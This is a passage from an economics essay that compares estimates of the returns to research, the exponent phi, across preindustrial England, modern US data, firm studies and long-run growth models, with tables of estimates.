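| 1 | 1.49 | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 4.2% |
| 0 | 1.40 | 3.5% |
| −2.1 | 1.30 | 1.6% |
| Estimated from wages | about 1 | 5% (3% to 8%) |

Every value of φ fails in the first result column. England had nearly the same population and technology in 1300 and in 1630, so the equation predicts the same growth rate at both dates, whatever its exponents. But England stagnated for three centuries after 1300 and had sustained growth after 1630. Either δ rose around 1600 or population is the wrong measure of research input. The test is not quite decisive, because true growth after 1600 could have been as low as 1% a decade. In that case, the equation predicts that productivity was only about 20% higher in 1600 than in 1300, and errors in medieval wages might hide part of that increase.

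The second acceleration is easier to explain, because a larger population accounts for most or all of it if φ is between 0 and 1. If φ were −2.1, the gains of the previous two centuries would have made further progress so much harder that growth should have slowed, and δ would have had to triple to produce the observed 5%.

This result depends heavily on how land is treated. Before steam power, people got most of their energy from food, animal feed and firewood, all of which needed land. Energy use in England and Wales then rose more than tenfold between 1700 and 1850, with coal supplying nearly all the increase. The preferred model counts the falling importance of land as structural change and leaves it out of productivity. If the land share is held constant instead, productivity growth jumps from 3% to 16% a decade, and population growth can't explain a jump that large unless φ is about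 2. If φ is 0.5, δ would have to triple to explain it.

Bouscasse and colleagues regard the choice as a matter of how detailed the model should be. But it matters a good deal for estimating φ, because the steam engine was an idea and one of its main effects was to free production from land. A measure of A that omits this effect probably understates the flow of new ideas during industrialization.

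### Ideas that crossed borders

English population may be the wrong input for these calculations, because the English did not invent everything they used. Europe's population is a reasonable alternative. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones put it at about 80 million in 1300, 60 million in 1400, 100 million in 1600 and 180 million in 1800. On those figures, the average for 1600–1800 was about 1.7 times the average for 1300–1600.

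This explains only a small part of the puzzle. With λ = 1, growth of 2% a decade after 1600 would imply growth of about 1.2% a decade before 1600, so productivity should still have risen by 30 to 40% between 1300 and 1600. λ would have to be about 3 to bring the earlier growth rate down to Kremer's 0.4%, which would mean that doubling the number of people multiplied the flow of ideas by eight.

A harder objection is that growth after 1600 may have come from copying. Skilled workers fleeing religious persecution on the Continent settled in England, and foreign trade expanded rapidly. If English producers were adopting techniques already in use elsewhere, the acceleration reflects when those techniques arrived and is weak evidence of how hard new ones were to find. The English δ would then partly reflect the speed of copying, and it could have risen around 1600 without a similar rise in Europe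 as a whole.

Statistical work on Britain supports the importance of foreign ideas but can't settle what happened around 1600. In *Four Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Madsen, Ang and Banerjee (2010) found that British labour productivity usually grew faster when the stock of foreign patents grew faster, but their foreign patent data begin only in 1791. They also cite the historian Joel Mokyr's view that British engineers and craftsmen turned Continental ideas into practical applications, and note that the long and variable delay between an idea and its use makes this view hard to test.

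Madsen (2016), in *Human Accomplishment and Growth in Britain since 1270*, goes back much further by counting great scientists and significant inventions. The study relates output per worker to average years of schooling and to knowledge created by scientists in Britain and in ten nearby countries, while allowing for capital and for land per person. It concludes that education, domestic innovation and knowledge from abroad all contributed to British growth between 1270 and 2011. The regressions relate the stock of knowledge to output, not to the discovery of new knowledge, so they yield no value for φ.

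Madsen's evidence shows that the whole population is a crude measure of L. Madsen cites research by Ralf Meisenzahl and Mokyr, who found that 25% of British inventors born between 1660 and 1800 whose background is known had a university degree. On average, only about 0.03% of working-age people had one between 1600 and 1800. If the educated share of the population rose, the number of potential inventors grew faster than the population, and using population for L would make the difference appear as an increase in δ.

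The same study illustrates how units affect φ. Between 1625 and 2009, the stock of patents rose about 3.2% for each 1% rise in the stock of significant inventions. If both series described the same underlying progress, a φ of −2.1 measured in significant inventions would be about 0.04 measured in patents.

### Patents and the dilution of research

Madsen and colleagues designed their four-century study mainly to choose between two theories of growth. One is semi-endogenous growth, in which φ is below 1. The other is Schumpeterian growth, the attempt to keep φ at 1 by assuming that new products dilute research effort. A general equation covers both theories:

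g_A = δ · (X/Q)^λ · A^(φ−1)

X is research input and Q is the number of product varieties. Semi-endogenous theory leaves Q out. In Schumpeterian theory, Q grows in proportion to the labour force, so growth stays constant as long as research per worker does.

No records of research spending exist for 1620, so the study measures X by patent applications from British residents and Q by the labour force. Patents miss many inventions, although 87% of the great British inventors between 1750 and 1930 took out at least one. A more serious problem is that a patent records the result of research. If patents measure new ideas rather than the effort behind them, a link between patents and growth shows only that inventions raise productivity, which both theories accept.

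The study first checks which series keep a stable relation over the long run. Semi-endogenous theory predicts a stable relation between output per worker and patents, after accounting for capital, land and population. Depending on the period, a 1% increase in patents was associated with a rise in output per worker of 0.05% to 5.5%, and in two of the six periods the relation had the opposite sign to the one predicted.

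Patents and the labour force moved together, as Schumpeterian theory requires, but patents rose by an estimated 2.2% to 3.3% for each 1% rise in the labour force, rather than the 1% the theory predicts. Patents per worker therefore rose for most of the period and levelled off only after about 1890. This doesn't rule out the theory, since rising research intensity could have produced faster growth, but it fits poorly with the steady state assumed in the test.

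The second test uses patenting to explain growth in output per worker over five-year intervals. Growth in patents had no significant effect in any period, but the logarithm of patents per worker usually did. Its coefficient was 1.5 to 1.6 for the full period from 1620 to 2005, which means that doubling patents per worker adds about one percentage point to yearly growth. Madsen and colleagues take this as very strong support for the Schumpeterian theory, and therefore for φ = 1.

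That conclusion is too strong. In semi-endogenous theory, research growth alone determines technology growth only when the economy is in steady growth, and an economy with φ = 0.5 takes many decades to approach that state. Patent growth over one five-year interval should therefore be a weak predictor of productivity growth in the next. A better test would include the level of technology, because φ = 1 implies that this level has no effect on technology growth once research per product is held fixed.

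The fitted model is also less accurate than one would expect from its significance levels. Yearly growth in output per worker was 1.1 percentage points higher in 1851–1915 than in 1760–1850. According to the model, more patents per worker should have raised growth by 1.8 points and slower population growth by another 1.5, a total three times the actual increase.

### Growth by constant amounts

Both theories expect steady percentage growth under the right conditions. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity instead rises by roughly the same absolute amount each year, with occasional breaks when the yearly amount changes:

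A(t+1) − A(t) = b

Philippon has no direct measure of TFP for Britain before 1890 and instead uses income per person raised to the power two thirds. With the 1890 level set to 1, the series stays near 0.4 until about 1650. It then rises by 0.0014 a year until about 1830, when it reaches roughly 0.7, and by 0.0058 a year from then until the First World War. Between about 1650 and 1830, growth would have slowed from 0.35% to 0.2% a year as the same increment was added to a higher level.

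Philippon's first break comes about fifty years after the one Bouscasse and colleagues find, perhaps because he uses income per person and they use wages. Income per person is not corrected for the pressure of population on land, so it grows more slowly than productivity when population is growing. It also rises when people work more days. In the simplest version of the wage-based estimates, productivity growth rose from 3.2% a decade in 1600–1640 to 4.5% in 1680–1810, whereas constant increments imply that growth slows.

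Straight lines and exponential curves are also hard to tell apart in the British data. Growth before 1914 was so slow that the two look alike over a few decades, and Philippon finds that they forecast about equally well. The case for additive growth rests mostly on later data. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, infer from such data that φ is close to zero for the economy as a whole.

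Constant increments imply that φ is 0 only if research input, L, is also constant. But the English population grew by a factor of about 2.6 between 1650 and 1830. If the additional people all contributed to research, the yearly increment should have grown too, unless advancing technology made ideas harder to find. With λ = 1, keeping the increment constant would require a φ of about −1.7. Philippon acknowledges the problem and suggests that extra researchers may spread out over more products or face strongly diminishing returns.

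### Why a break is a change in δ

When φ is 0, the idea production function reduces to

dA/dt = δ · L^λ

and the right-hand side is Philippon's b. In 1830 b rose about fourfold while A stood at 0.7 both just before and just after. φ describes how the flow of new technology responds when A changes, so it can't account for a jump at an unchanged A. Such a jump has to come from δ or L. A typical population two and a half times as large as in the earlier era could explain more than half of it if λ is 1, which leaves δ to rise by a factor of about 1.7.

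If φ had instead risen from 0 to 0.5 in 1830, the line after the break would have curved upward, and by 1914 the yearly increment would have been about 30% larger than in 1830. Raising φ also changes the flow immediately, by a factor of A raised to the power of the change in φ, but that effect depends entirely on the units of A. With A at 0.7, the flow would have fallen by 16%. If Philippon had set the 1830 level to 1, there would have been no immediate effect.

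Philippon proposes a model in which a new era begins with a probability of 0.5 to 1% each year, perhaps because of a technology as widely useful as electricity. The new increment, δ, is proportional to the level of technology, A, at that moment. Within an era, existing technology does not speed up discovery, so φ is 0. Over many eras, δ rises roughly in proportion to A, and a single equation fitted to all of them would give a φ near 1. Estimates of φ would then be higher over long periods than over short ones, even if ordinary research had not changed. There are only three breaks in the data, in about 1650, 1830 and 1930, so it is hard to tell whether new increments are proportional to technology.

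## Estimates from modern research since the 1930s

The US national accounts record what firms and governments have spent on research since the 1930s, so economists studying this period don't have to use population or patents as a stand-in. The φ estimate of −2.1 comes from these records.

### Counting researchers and ideas

Bloom and colleagues measure the output of research by average TFP growth in each decade. From 1950 on, they use the official series for private business and add back the growth that official statisticians credit to research and other intellectual property. For the 1930s and 1940s, they use estimates by the economist Robert Gordon.

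Their choice to divide research spending by wages, instead of by a price index, matters more than it might seem. Research budgets pay for equipment as well as people, and equipment improves as technology advances. Suppose each unit of real resources R adds a fixed amount to technology:

dA/dt = α · R

If w is the wage, R buys the equivalent of L = R/w researchers. If wages also rise in proportion to A, then R is proportional to L · A, and the equation becomes

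dA/dt = α′ · L · A

The same research process has a φ of 0 when L is measured in goods and 1 when L is measured in people. With λ = 1, switching from goods to people always adds 1 to φ, so Bloom and colleagues' −2.1 would be about −3.1 if research were measured in goods. Estimates for ancient societies also count people, so the wage-based −2.1 is the right figure to compare with them.

With λ = 1, research productivity falls by (1−φ) percent for each one percent rise in A. American research productivity fell about 5% a year while TFP rose about 1.5% a year, which puts 1−φ a little above 3. The 2017 draft of Bloom and colleagues' paper gives 3.4. According to Erdil and colleagues, the version published in 2020 gives about 3.1, which implies an r of about 0.32.

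TFP grows so slowly that an error of one percentage point a year in the growth of research changes φ by about 0.7. The wage series could cause such an error. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, the wage of an equally able graduate rose faster than the series shows, and research spending bought fewer researchers than estimated. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) adds one point a year to wage growth as a rough correction, which lowers 1−φ to 2.5. Deflating research spending by GDP per person instead gives 2.6.

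The estimate of φ also depends on λ, which measures crowding. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a λ of 3/4 lowers the estimate of 1−φ. If r is held at 0.32, that λ gives a φ of about −1.3, or about −0.9 with the corrected wage series. The aggregate American data are fairly good evidence that φ is well below 1, provided λ is not close to zero, but −2.1 is one estimate in a wide range.

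### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Bloom and colleagues also estimated the exponent for individual fields. The table converts their results to φ and r, setting λ = 1 in every row. The aggregate figure comes from the published version and the others come from the 2017 draft. Where a row has two values, the first counts only research on breeding and genetic engineering, and the second adds research on protecting crops from pests and disease.

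| Field | Measure of technology | φ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, 1930–2015 | TFP | −2.1 | 0.32 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 0.8 | 5 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | −6.2 or −3.5 | 0.14 or 0.22 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | −5.3 or −2.8 | 0.16 or 0.26 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | −5.8 or −2.7 | 0.15 or 0.27 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | −1.5 or 1.9 | 0.40 or undefined |
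| Listed firms, three decades | Sales, market value, employment or sales per worker | −0.8 to 0.1 | 0.6 to 1.1 |

Chips have one of the highest exponents, even though they are the field where people most often say that ideas have become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew 35% a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. The ratio of the two rates, 6.8/35, gives a 1−φ of about 0.2. Research productivity fell quickly because the industry raised its research effort so quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the extra research was worth paying for because better chips are useful almost everywhere and so were in demand.

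Transistor counts may exaggerate how useful the progress was, so the appendix includes a calculation that uses TFP in the semiconductor industry instead. It gives a 1−φ of 0.3, which suggests that counting transistors does not fully explain the high φ for chips.

Medicine has no comparable φ because Bloom and colleagues measured progress there in years of life saved rather than as a growth rate. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure had fallen to just over one, and for breast cancer it had fallen from about 16 to less than one. But from 1975 to the mid-1980s, research productivity had risen in both cases. With a constant δ and a λ of 1, a fixed φ could explain a steady rise or a steady fall, but not a rise followed by a fall. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas may get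 easier to find before they get harder.

The firm data cover a much larger part of the economy, but sales and market value are crude measures of ideas. Among 469 firms observed over three decades, research effort rose by a factor of 3.8, while sales growth per researcher fell by a factor of 9.2. Research productivity rose at about 12% of the firms. The main sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank, but with them included, the fall is still by a factor of 6.0 to 7.9. A harder problem is that firms tend to grow more slowly as they mature, even if they have as many ideas available as before.

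Work on other countries gives broadly similar results. The economist Matt Clancy reviews it in What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. Boeing and Hünermund found a similar decline among German firms and a steeper one among Chinese firms. Miyagawa and Ishikawa found rises in some Japanese manufacturing industries and falls in others between 1996 and 2015. The overall decline was not statistically significant.

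### Comparing eras when fields differ this much

The estimates of φ from a study of ancient population and a study of American TFP, 0.5 and −2.1, differ by 2.6. Within a single country and half a century, the estimates for chips and corn differ by 4.3 to 7. Changing only the definition of corn research moves the corn estimate by 2.7. The gap of 2.6 between the first two studies is therefore not surprising, even if nothing about research changed between the two eras.

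Part of the spread comes from units, since an extra bushel per acre and an extra transistor per chip have very different effects on output. The rest suggests that φ differs between fields. If so, the exponent for a whole economy depends on which fields people work in and how much each contributes to output.

An invented example gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose fields that make up 5% of the economy have an r of 5, as chips do, and the other 95% have an r of 0.07. If research grows at the same rate everywhere, the economy's r is

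0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.07 ≈ 0.32

which is the American figure. If the fast fields made up 10% of the economy instead, r would be about 0.56 and the implied φ would be −0.8 instead of −2.1. The exponent within each field is the same in both cases.

So a difference in the aggregate φ between eras could come from a change in what people were trying to improve. Early farmers worked mainly on food, shelter and tools, while a modern economy also does research on drugs, software and aircraft. This doesn't imply that φ was higher in ancient times. Judging by most of the modern crop figures, an economy that only improved its crops would have a very low φ. But those figures come from decades of intensive breeding and may be a poor guide to the first few thousand years of farming.

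### Percentage gains and absolute gains

Clancy illustrates the objection to counting ideas in percentages by describing a cook who invents one recipe a year. The cook's collection grows by 10% a year when it holds ten recipes and by 1% when it holds a hundred, but inventing a recipe is as easy as ever.

Clancy first replies that growth models with constant research productivity do assume constant absolute gains, but per unit of real resources rather than per researcher. As the economy grows, the cook gets better kitchens and more cookbooks, which should be enough to keep the percentage rate steady. This is the switch from goods to people derived above. This reply shows that Bloom and colleagues test the models against their own assumptions, but not that anyone should have expected exponential growth. Clancy's second reply is that people care about percentage rates because they are used to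 them, which is true but has no bearing on φ.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the same objection using chips. Chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, after 25 doublings, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers. This seems right for chips. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, the number of transistors each researcher adds per year has grown more than 150,000-fold since 1971, as a φ of 0.8 already implies.

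The objection explains much less of the decline for the economy as a whole. TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s while percentage growth per researcher fell 41-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher fell by a factor of about 14. Absolute output per researcher also fell for new drugs. Bloom and colleagues count the drugs that American regulators approved each year and find that approvals per effective researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, so that the fall from 1970 to 2014 was fivefold.

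Additive growth is therefore even harder to reconcile with the growth in research input in the United States than in Britain. The yearly addition to American TFP grew by a factor of about 1.7 while research effort grew 23-fold. With φ = 0, this requires a λ of about 0.17, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 12%.

### Which research to count

Alexey Guzey and colleagues argued in 2021 that the findings don't hold under other reasonable measures of research input, especially for chips. A related criticism is that researchers came to pursue goals that the output measure leaves out, such as chips that use less power or crops that resist drought.

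For chips, the size of the decline depends heavily on which firms' spending is counted. Bloom and colleagues' main estimate is 18-fold. Weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors reduces the estimate to 8-fold, a broader measure raises it to 26-fold, and counting Intel alone raises it to 347-fold. But chip density grew so fast that φ changes little, from about 0.9 for an 8-fold decline to about 0.6 for a 347-fold decline.

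The blog Nintil had rechecked the chip data in 2020, before Guzey's criticism appeared. Intel, which dominates the industry's research spending, increased its own 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD increased its spending 2.4-fold. Intel could plausibly have become bad at research while ideas stayed as easy to find. So Nintil left out chip designers and counted only the manufacturer TSMC and the suppliers of manufacturing equipment. Effective research still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015, whether deflated by wages or by consumer prices. If transistor counts grew 35% a year over that period, φ is about 0.65.

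Clancy responds to the objection that research goals changed by calculating how large the change would have to be. Corn research rose between 6-fold and 20-fold, so the share aimed at yields would need to have fallen by 83% to 95% for research on yields to have stayed as productive as before. Some research probably did move to other goals, but a shift that large is hard to believe.

These replies are convincing for chips and corn, where research and result are closely matched, but weaker for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues said they dropped many possible case studies, including the price of light, because they could not match the research to the result. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper. TFP has the same problem on a far larger scale. Ideas from abroad also raise American TFP, though Bloom and colleagues report in their appendix that counting researchers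 in all OECD countries would make the fall in research productivity about as large or larger.

### Why the data identify r but not φ

Erdil and colleagues re-analysed the American series for 1948 to 2014 and tried to estimate λ and φ separately, without assuming that λ is 1. Their model allows for random changes in TFP each year, and they looked for the parameters that make the actual history most likely.

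| Quantity | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1−φ | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| r, if λ is positive | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The best estimate of φ is thus about −4.4, with a very large margin of error, while r is fairly precise and close to Bloom and colleagues' value. The precision differs because research and technology both grew smoothly. The next table compares three pairs of exponents with an r of 0.32. In each case, research input rises tenfold and A rises by a factor of 2.1.

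| λ | 1−φ | Effect of more research on the growth rate | Effect of higher A on the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 3.2 times as high | 3.2 times as low |
| 1 | 3.1 | 10 times as high | 10 times as low |
| 2 | 6.2 | 100 times as high | 100 times as low |

The two effects cancel in every row, so all three pairs predict a constant growth rate. Telling them apart would require a period when research moved sharply away from its trend. If research suddenly doubled, growth would rise by 41% with a λ of 0.5 and quadruple with a λ of 2, before A had risen in response. American research spending had few such jumps, and TFP is noisy from year to year.

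The correlation between the two series is 0.974. When two explanatory variables have a correlation of ρ, the number of observations that help to separate their effects shrinks by a factor of 1−ρ². With 67 years of data,

67 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3

so nearly seven decades of statistics are worth about three observations for this purpose. The correlation does no such damage to r, which depends only on how fast the two series grew relative to each other. Dividing yearly TFP growth of 1.41% by yearly research growth of 5.15% gives 0.27, about the same as the full model does. This shortcut can mislead when growth is far from steady. For a chess program, Erdil and colleagues found that it made r almost three times too high. It remains common all the same, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a version of it for AI software.

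Even the estimate of r depends on λ being positive. If λ were 0 and φ were 1, TFP would grow at a constant rate whatever researchers did, and r would have no meaning. The American data don't rule out a λ of 0. The usual test gives a p-value of 0.13, and when Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 simulated or resampled histories, six of the estimates of λ were negative. They conclude that the data alone barely support the claim that this measure of research affects TFP, which they say strengthens Guzey's criticism.

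Three effective observations can't rule out much, and a λ of 1 is also consistent with them, so this result isn't evidence that research has no effect. There are also good reasons from outside the data to think that growth would slow if people stopped doing research. But the test does undermine confidence in a precise φ. A φ of 0.5 is about two standard errors from the best estimate, at the edge of the range consistent with the American data. Even then, r would have to stay near 0.25, so λ would have to be about 0.12. Applying φ = 0.5 to modern America therefore implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by less than a tenth.

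Erdil and colleagues describe two meta-analyses by the economists Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira that point in that direction. The first, from 2018, found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas (φ somewhat below 1). The second, from 2020, found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input (λ well below 1). Both are hard to compare with Bloom and colleagues' −2.1, because many studies of idea production measure output in patents and the value of φ depends on the units. But they suggest that λ = 1, which Bloom and colleagues assumed to get −2.1, is at the high end of economists' estimates.

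### Higher returns to research inside firms

Some recent work with firm-level data appears to contradict the idea that research productivity is falling. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used confidential Census Bureau records on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. They treat a firm's past research as a stock of knowledge that loses value as rivals bring out better products, and they estimate how much a firm's productivity rises when this stock grows by 1%. That elasticity rose substantially, and the marginal return, which is the extra revenue from one more dollar of research stock, doubled.

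In theory, firms should invest in research until the marginal return equals the cost of holding the stock of knowledge, which is roughly the interest rate plus the rate at which that knowledge becomes obsolete. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research both fell, so Ando and colleagues infer that obsolescence must have risen. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the required return rose from 20% to 40% while the real interest rate stayed at 5%, obsolescence would have risen from 15% to 35% a year. Separate estimates, based on how firms respond to their rivals' research, also suggest a sharp rise.

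Ando and colleagues explain how this could fit with slow growth in a different summary of the same work. They write that higher obsolescence slows the accumulation of research capital and so reduces its contribution to productivity. If a firm's research spending grows 4% a year, its stock of research capital equals about five years of spending when obsolescence is 15%, but only about two and a half when it is 35%. However, once the stock has adjusted to the new rate, it grows as fast as spending again, so obsolescence would have to keep rising to hold growth down for decades.

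None of this contradicts a low φ, because the elasticity describes what a firm gains from its own research, while φ describes how everyone's existing technology affects the search for more. A firm can gain by taking customers from a rival, which raises its revenue much more than it raises the economy's output. Obsolescence in this sense also lowers the value of an idea to its owner without removing the idea from society. When a better smartphone drives an older one off the market, the knowledge in the older one is still available to everyone else.

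Ando and colleagues also argue that if research productivity had really fallen by 8 to 10% a year, managers would have noticed and cut their research budgets, but budgets grew. However, a 1% improvement is worth more to a firm with a larger market, so spending can rise while research productivity falls, as Bloom and colleagues argue it did for chips.

### Whether growth has become harder to find instead of ideas

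In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separate two steps that Bloom and colleagues treat as one: turning research into ideas and turning ideas into growth. They matched patents to all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose across all these firms but fell among listed firms, which suggests that earlier studies based on listed firms were misleading. Patents that other firms cite, and patents that a separate measure identifies as breakthroughs, also rose relative to research, even among listed firms.

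When a firm raised its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% at the end. This is evidence more about λ than about φ, because it shows how patents respond to more research at a given time. The trend in patenting after allowing for research is more relevant to φ and δ, and it declined significantly in only two of the 18 versions that Fort and colleagues estimated.

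If patents are the units of technology, these results count against a negative φ. With λ = 1 and a constant δ, a φ below 0 means that each unit of research yields fewer patents as the stock grows, but yields rose. The results are compatible with any φ between 0 and 1, so they don't establish Romer's value of 1. They are also compatible with a φ of −2.1 in units of TFP, if the number of patents grew several times as fast as their combined effect on output.

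Changes in patent law or in firms' habits could have inflated the number of patents. Fort and colleagues reply that the link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker would then have weakened, and it didn't. The reply is fair, although some of this growth could again have come at the expense of rivals. The growth that patents and the other measured characteristics of firms don't explain did decline, particularly after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may have begun to benefit less from one another's ideas. They also mention that regulation and market structure can affect growth.

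These explanations imply different things about φ. If regulation or weaker competition slowed growth, TFP understates the flow of ideas and the American estimate of φ is too low. If firms benefit less from one another's ideas because those ideas have become harder to build on, that is close to what a low φ means. The firm data don't yet show which happened.

Fort and colleagues also point out that the method used by Bloom and colleagues can fit any period or industry exactly if a suitable φ is chosen for each. For example, American research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, so the method would give a φ above 1 for that decade. Few economists would conclude that the nature of discovery changed for ten years and then changed back. Estimating a single φ for 1930 to 2015 averages over such episodes, but it assumes that φ is constant without testing whether it is.

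## Whether the estimates from different eras really disagree

The φ of 0.5 comes from Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001). Its model reproduces both the Malthusian past and the modern rise in incomes with the same φ, but this result also depends on another part of the equation.

### How Jones arrived at 0.5

Output in the model depends on technology, labour and a fixed amount of land, T:

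Y = A^σ · L_Y^(1−γ) · T^γ

L_Y is the labour that produces goods, and γ is the land share. New technology follows the usual idea production function, with research labour as its input.

Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that people in this model divide their time between producing goods, doing research and raising children. At very low incomes, births and deaths balance. As incomes rise, fewer people die, and parents have more children because they can feed themselves with less work. At still higher incomes, people choose work over more children because wages are high, and births fall faster than deaths. Population growth therefore rises with income at first and then declines.

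The simulated history begins with few people and very slow progress. More people produce more ideas, which support more people, and growth accelerates until birth rates fall. After that, population and technology grow at steady rates. The acceleration happens only if

λσ/(1−φ) > γ

With σ = 1, this is the earlier condition that r must exceed the land share. The modern American r of 0.32 narrowly fails it if γ is one third.

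According to Davidson, Jones chose φ = 0.5 by trying several values and keeping the one that seemed to fit best. The 0.5 therefore has no standard error, and it depends on the values Jones gave to everything else. He keeps λ between 0 and 1, so r is below 2. If λ were 0.75, for example, r would be 1.5.

### What changes so that φ can stay constant

With every parameter fixed, the model doesn't match how suddenly living standards rose. Jones gets a better fit by adding improvements in institutions that reward innovation, such as property rights and patents. He represents these improvements as a rise in the share of output paid to inventors, which draws more people into research. In a simulation without the twentieth century's increases in that share, modern growth begins more than 300 years later.

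So φ can be constant in this model because research effort per person is not. Write s for the fraction of labour that goes into research and L for total labour. The equation becomes

dA/dt = δ · s^λ · L^λ · A^φ

Someone with only population figures would measure δ · s^λ as the research multiplier. If λ is 0.75, a tenfold rise in s would look like a 5.6-fold rise in δ.

Jones chose the institutional improvements to match history, so a different φ could fit about as well with different improvements. Suppose technology triples, as American TFP roughly did between the 1930s and the 2000s. Changing φ from 0.5 to −2.1 lowers the growth rate at the end of the period by a factor of 3^2.6, or about 17. With λ = 1, s would have to rise by a factor 17 times larger to offset this. That is a large increase, but research effort per American did rise about ninefold over that period.

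### An exponent that falls when the sample starts later

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models gross world product, the total output of the world, since 10,000 BC or earlier. In the simplified version that Davidson analyses, technology grows according to

dA/dt = s_A · Y · A^φ_A

minus a term for technology that people lose. Y is output and s_A is the constant share of it that goes into research.

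Davidson reports φ_A values of 0.2 for the full sample from 10,000 BC, −1.3 for the sample starting in AD 1000, and −3 from Roodman's application of the model to Bloom and colleagues' American data. The falling values suggest that ideas became harder to find, but φ_A is not quite the same as φ in the earlier estimates, because the model uses economic output instead of people as the research input.

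To convert one into the other, write output as income per person, y, times the number of people, L. If y grows in proportion to A^k, then

dA/dt = constant · L · A^(φ_A + k)

and therefore φ = φ_A + k. In a Malthusian economy income per person hardly changes, so k is close to 0 and the two exponents agree. In a modern economy where incomes grow about as fast as technology, k is about 1. The −3 therefore becomes about −2, which is close to Bloom and colleagues' own figure. The sample from AD 1000 covers both kinds of economy, so its −1.3 corresponds to a φ somewhere between −1.3 and −0.3.

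This conversion also means that φ and φ_A can't both have been constant through industrialization. If φ_A had stayed at 0.2, φ would have risen from 0.2 to about 1.2 when incomes began to grow. Growth would then accelerate even if the number of people grew at a steady rate. Davidson makes a similar argument using a model with capital. If capital's exponent is 0.4, growth accelerates for any φ_A above −0.67, even when population growth doesn't respond to income. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year for more than a century without accelerating, so a φ_A of 0.2 is not credible for the modern period. This objection doesn't apply to Jones's 0.5, which is a φ for people and is below 1.

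Davidson suggests that returns to research may have become steeper over time. He also warns that the estimate of 0.2 may include the effect of one-off changes, such as better institutions for research and business. Jones had to add this kind of change explicitly. Roodman's equation has no separate term for it, so in a fit to the whole period, its effect can only be attributed to φ_A or to chance.

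### The estimates together

The table lists the main aggregate estimates. The third row is the rough calculation from Kremer's average growth rates before and after AD 1, with a land share of one third. The values for Roodman's model are in its own units, with output as the research input.

| Estimate | Period | Research input | Measure of technology | λ | φ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's 2001 model | Last 10,000 years | Labour spent on research | Whatever reproduces population and income | Below 1 | 0.5 | Below 2 |
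| Kremer | 1,000,000 BC to 1990 | Population | Inferred from population and modern growth | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Kremer's averages | 10,000 BC to AD 1600 | Population | Inferred from population | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Oceanian toolkits | Around European contact | Population | Number of tool types | 1 | −2.6 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
| Roodman's model | From 10,000 BC | Output | Inferred from world output | 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
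| Roodman's model | From AD 1000 | Output | Inferred from world output | 1 | −1.3 | 0.43 |
| Roodman's model, American data | Since the 1930s | Output | TFP | 1 | −3 | 0.25 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 1930 to 2015 | Researchers | TFP | 1 | −2.1 | 0.32 |
| Erdil and colleagues | 1948 to 2014 | Researchers | TFP | 1.33 | −4.4 | 0.25 |

Differences in λ explain little of the spread, because r also varies by a factor of about eight. But every positive φ in the table comes from a sample that includes both ancient and industrial times. The estimates from preindustrial evidence alone and from twentieth-century America alone are negative. These estimates are rough, especially the toolkit one, but they don't support the idea that φ was high in the distant past and is low today.

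### Population against researchers

The measure of research input also differs between eras, since the ancient estimates count everyone and Bloom and colleagues count only researchers. The American population grew about 1.1% a year between 1930 and 2015, from about 123 million to about 321 million, while measured research effort grew about 4.3% a year.

If one treats modern America the way Kremer treats the ancient world, with population as the input and λ = 1, TFP growth of 1.5% a year gives

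φ = 1 − 1.1/1.5 ≈ 0.25

This is much closer to 0.5 than to −2.1. Changing only the definition of L moves the American estimate by more than two, which is most of the gap between the eras.

That doesn't make 0.25 the better estimate for modern research. Firms and governments did hire many more scientists and engineers, and using population as the input includes that increase in δ. But formal research spending probably overstates the growth in L. Before firms had research departments, mechanics, farmers and workshop owners improved their methods without anyone recording the time as research. As some of that work moved into laboratories, measured input grew more than actual effort did. If the true input grew 2.7% a year, halfway between the two measured rates, φ would be −0.8.

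Ancient estimates of φ use population to measure the input to invention, which may make them too high. If cities and writing gave a larger share of people the chance to invent, the effective input grew faster than population, and the true φ was lower. Correcting this error and the opposite one in modern estimates would bring the two closer together, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

### How much land has to matter

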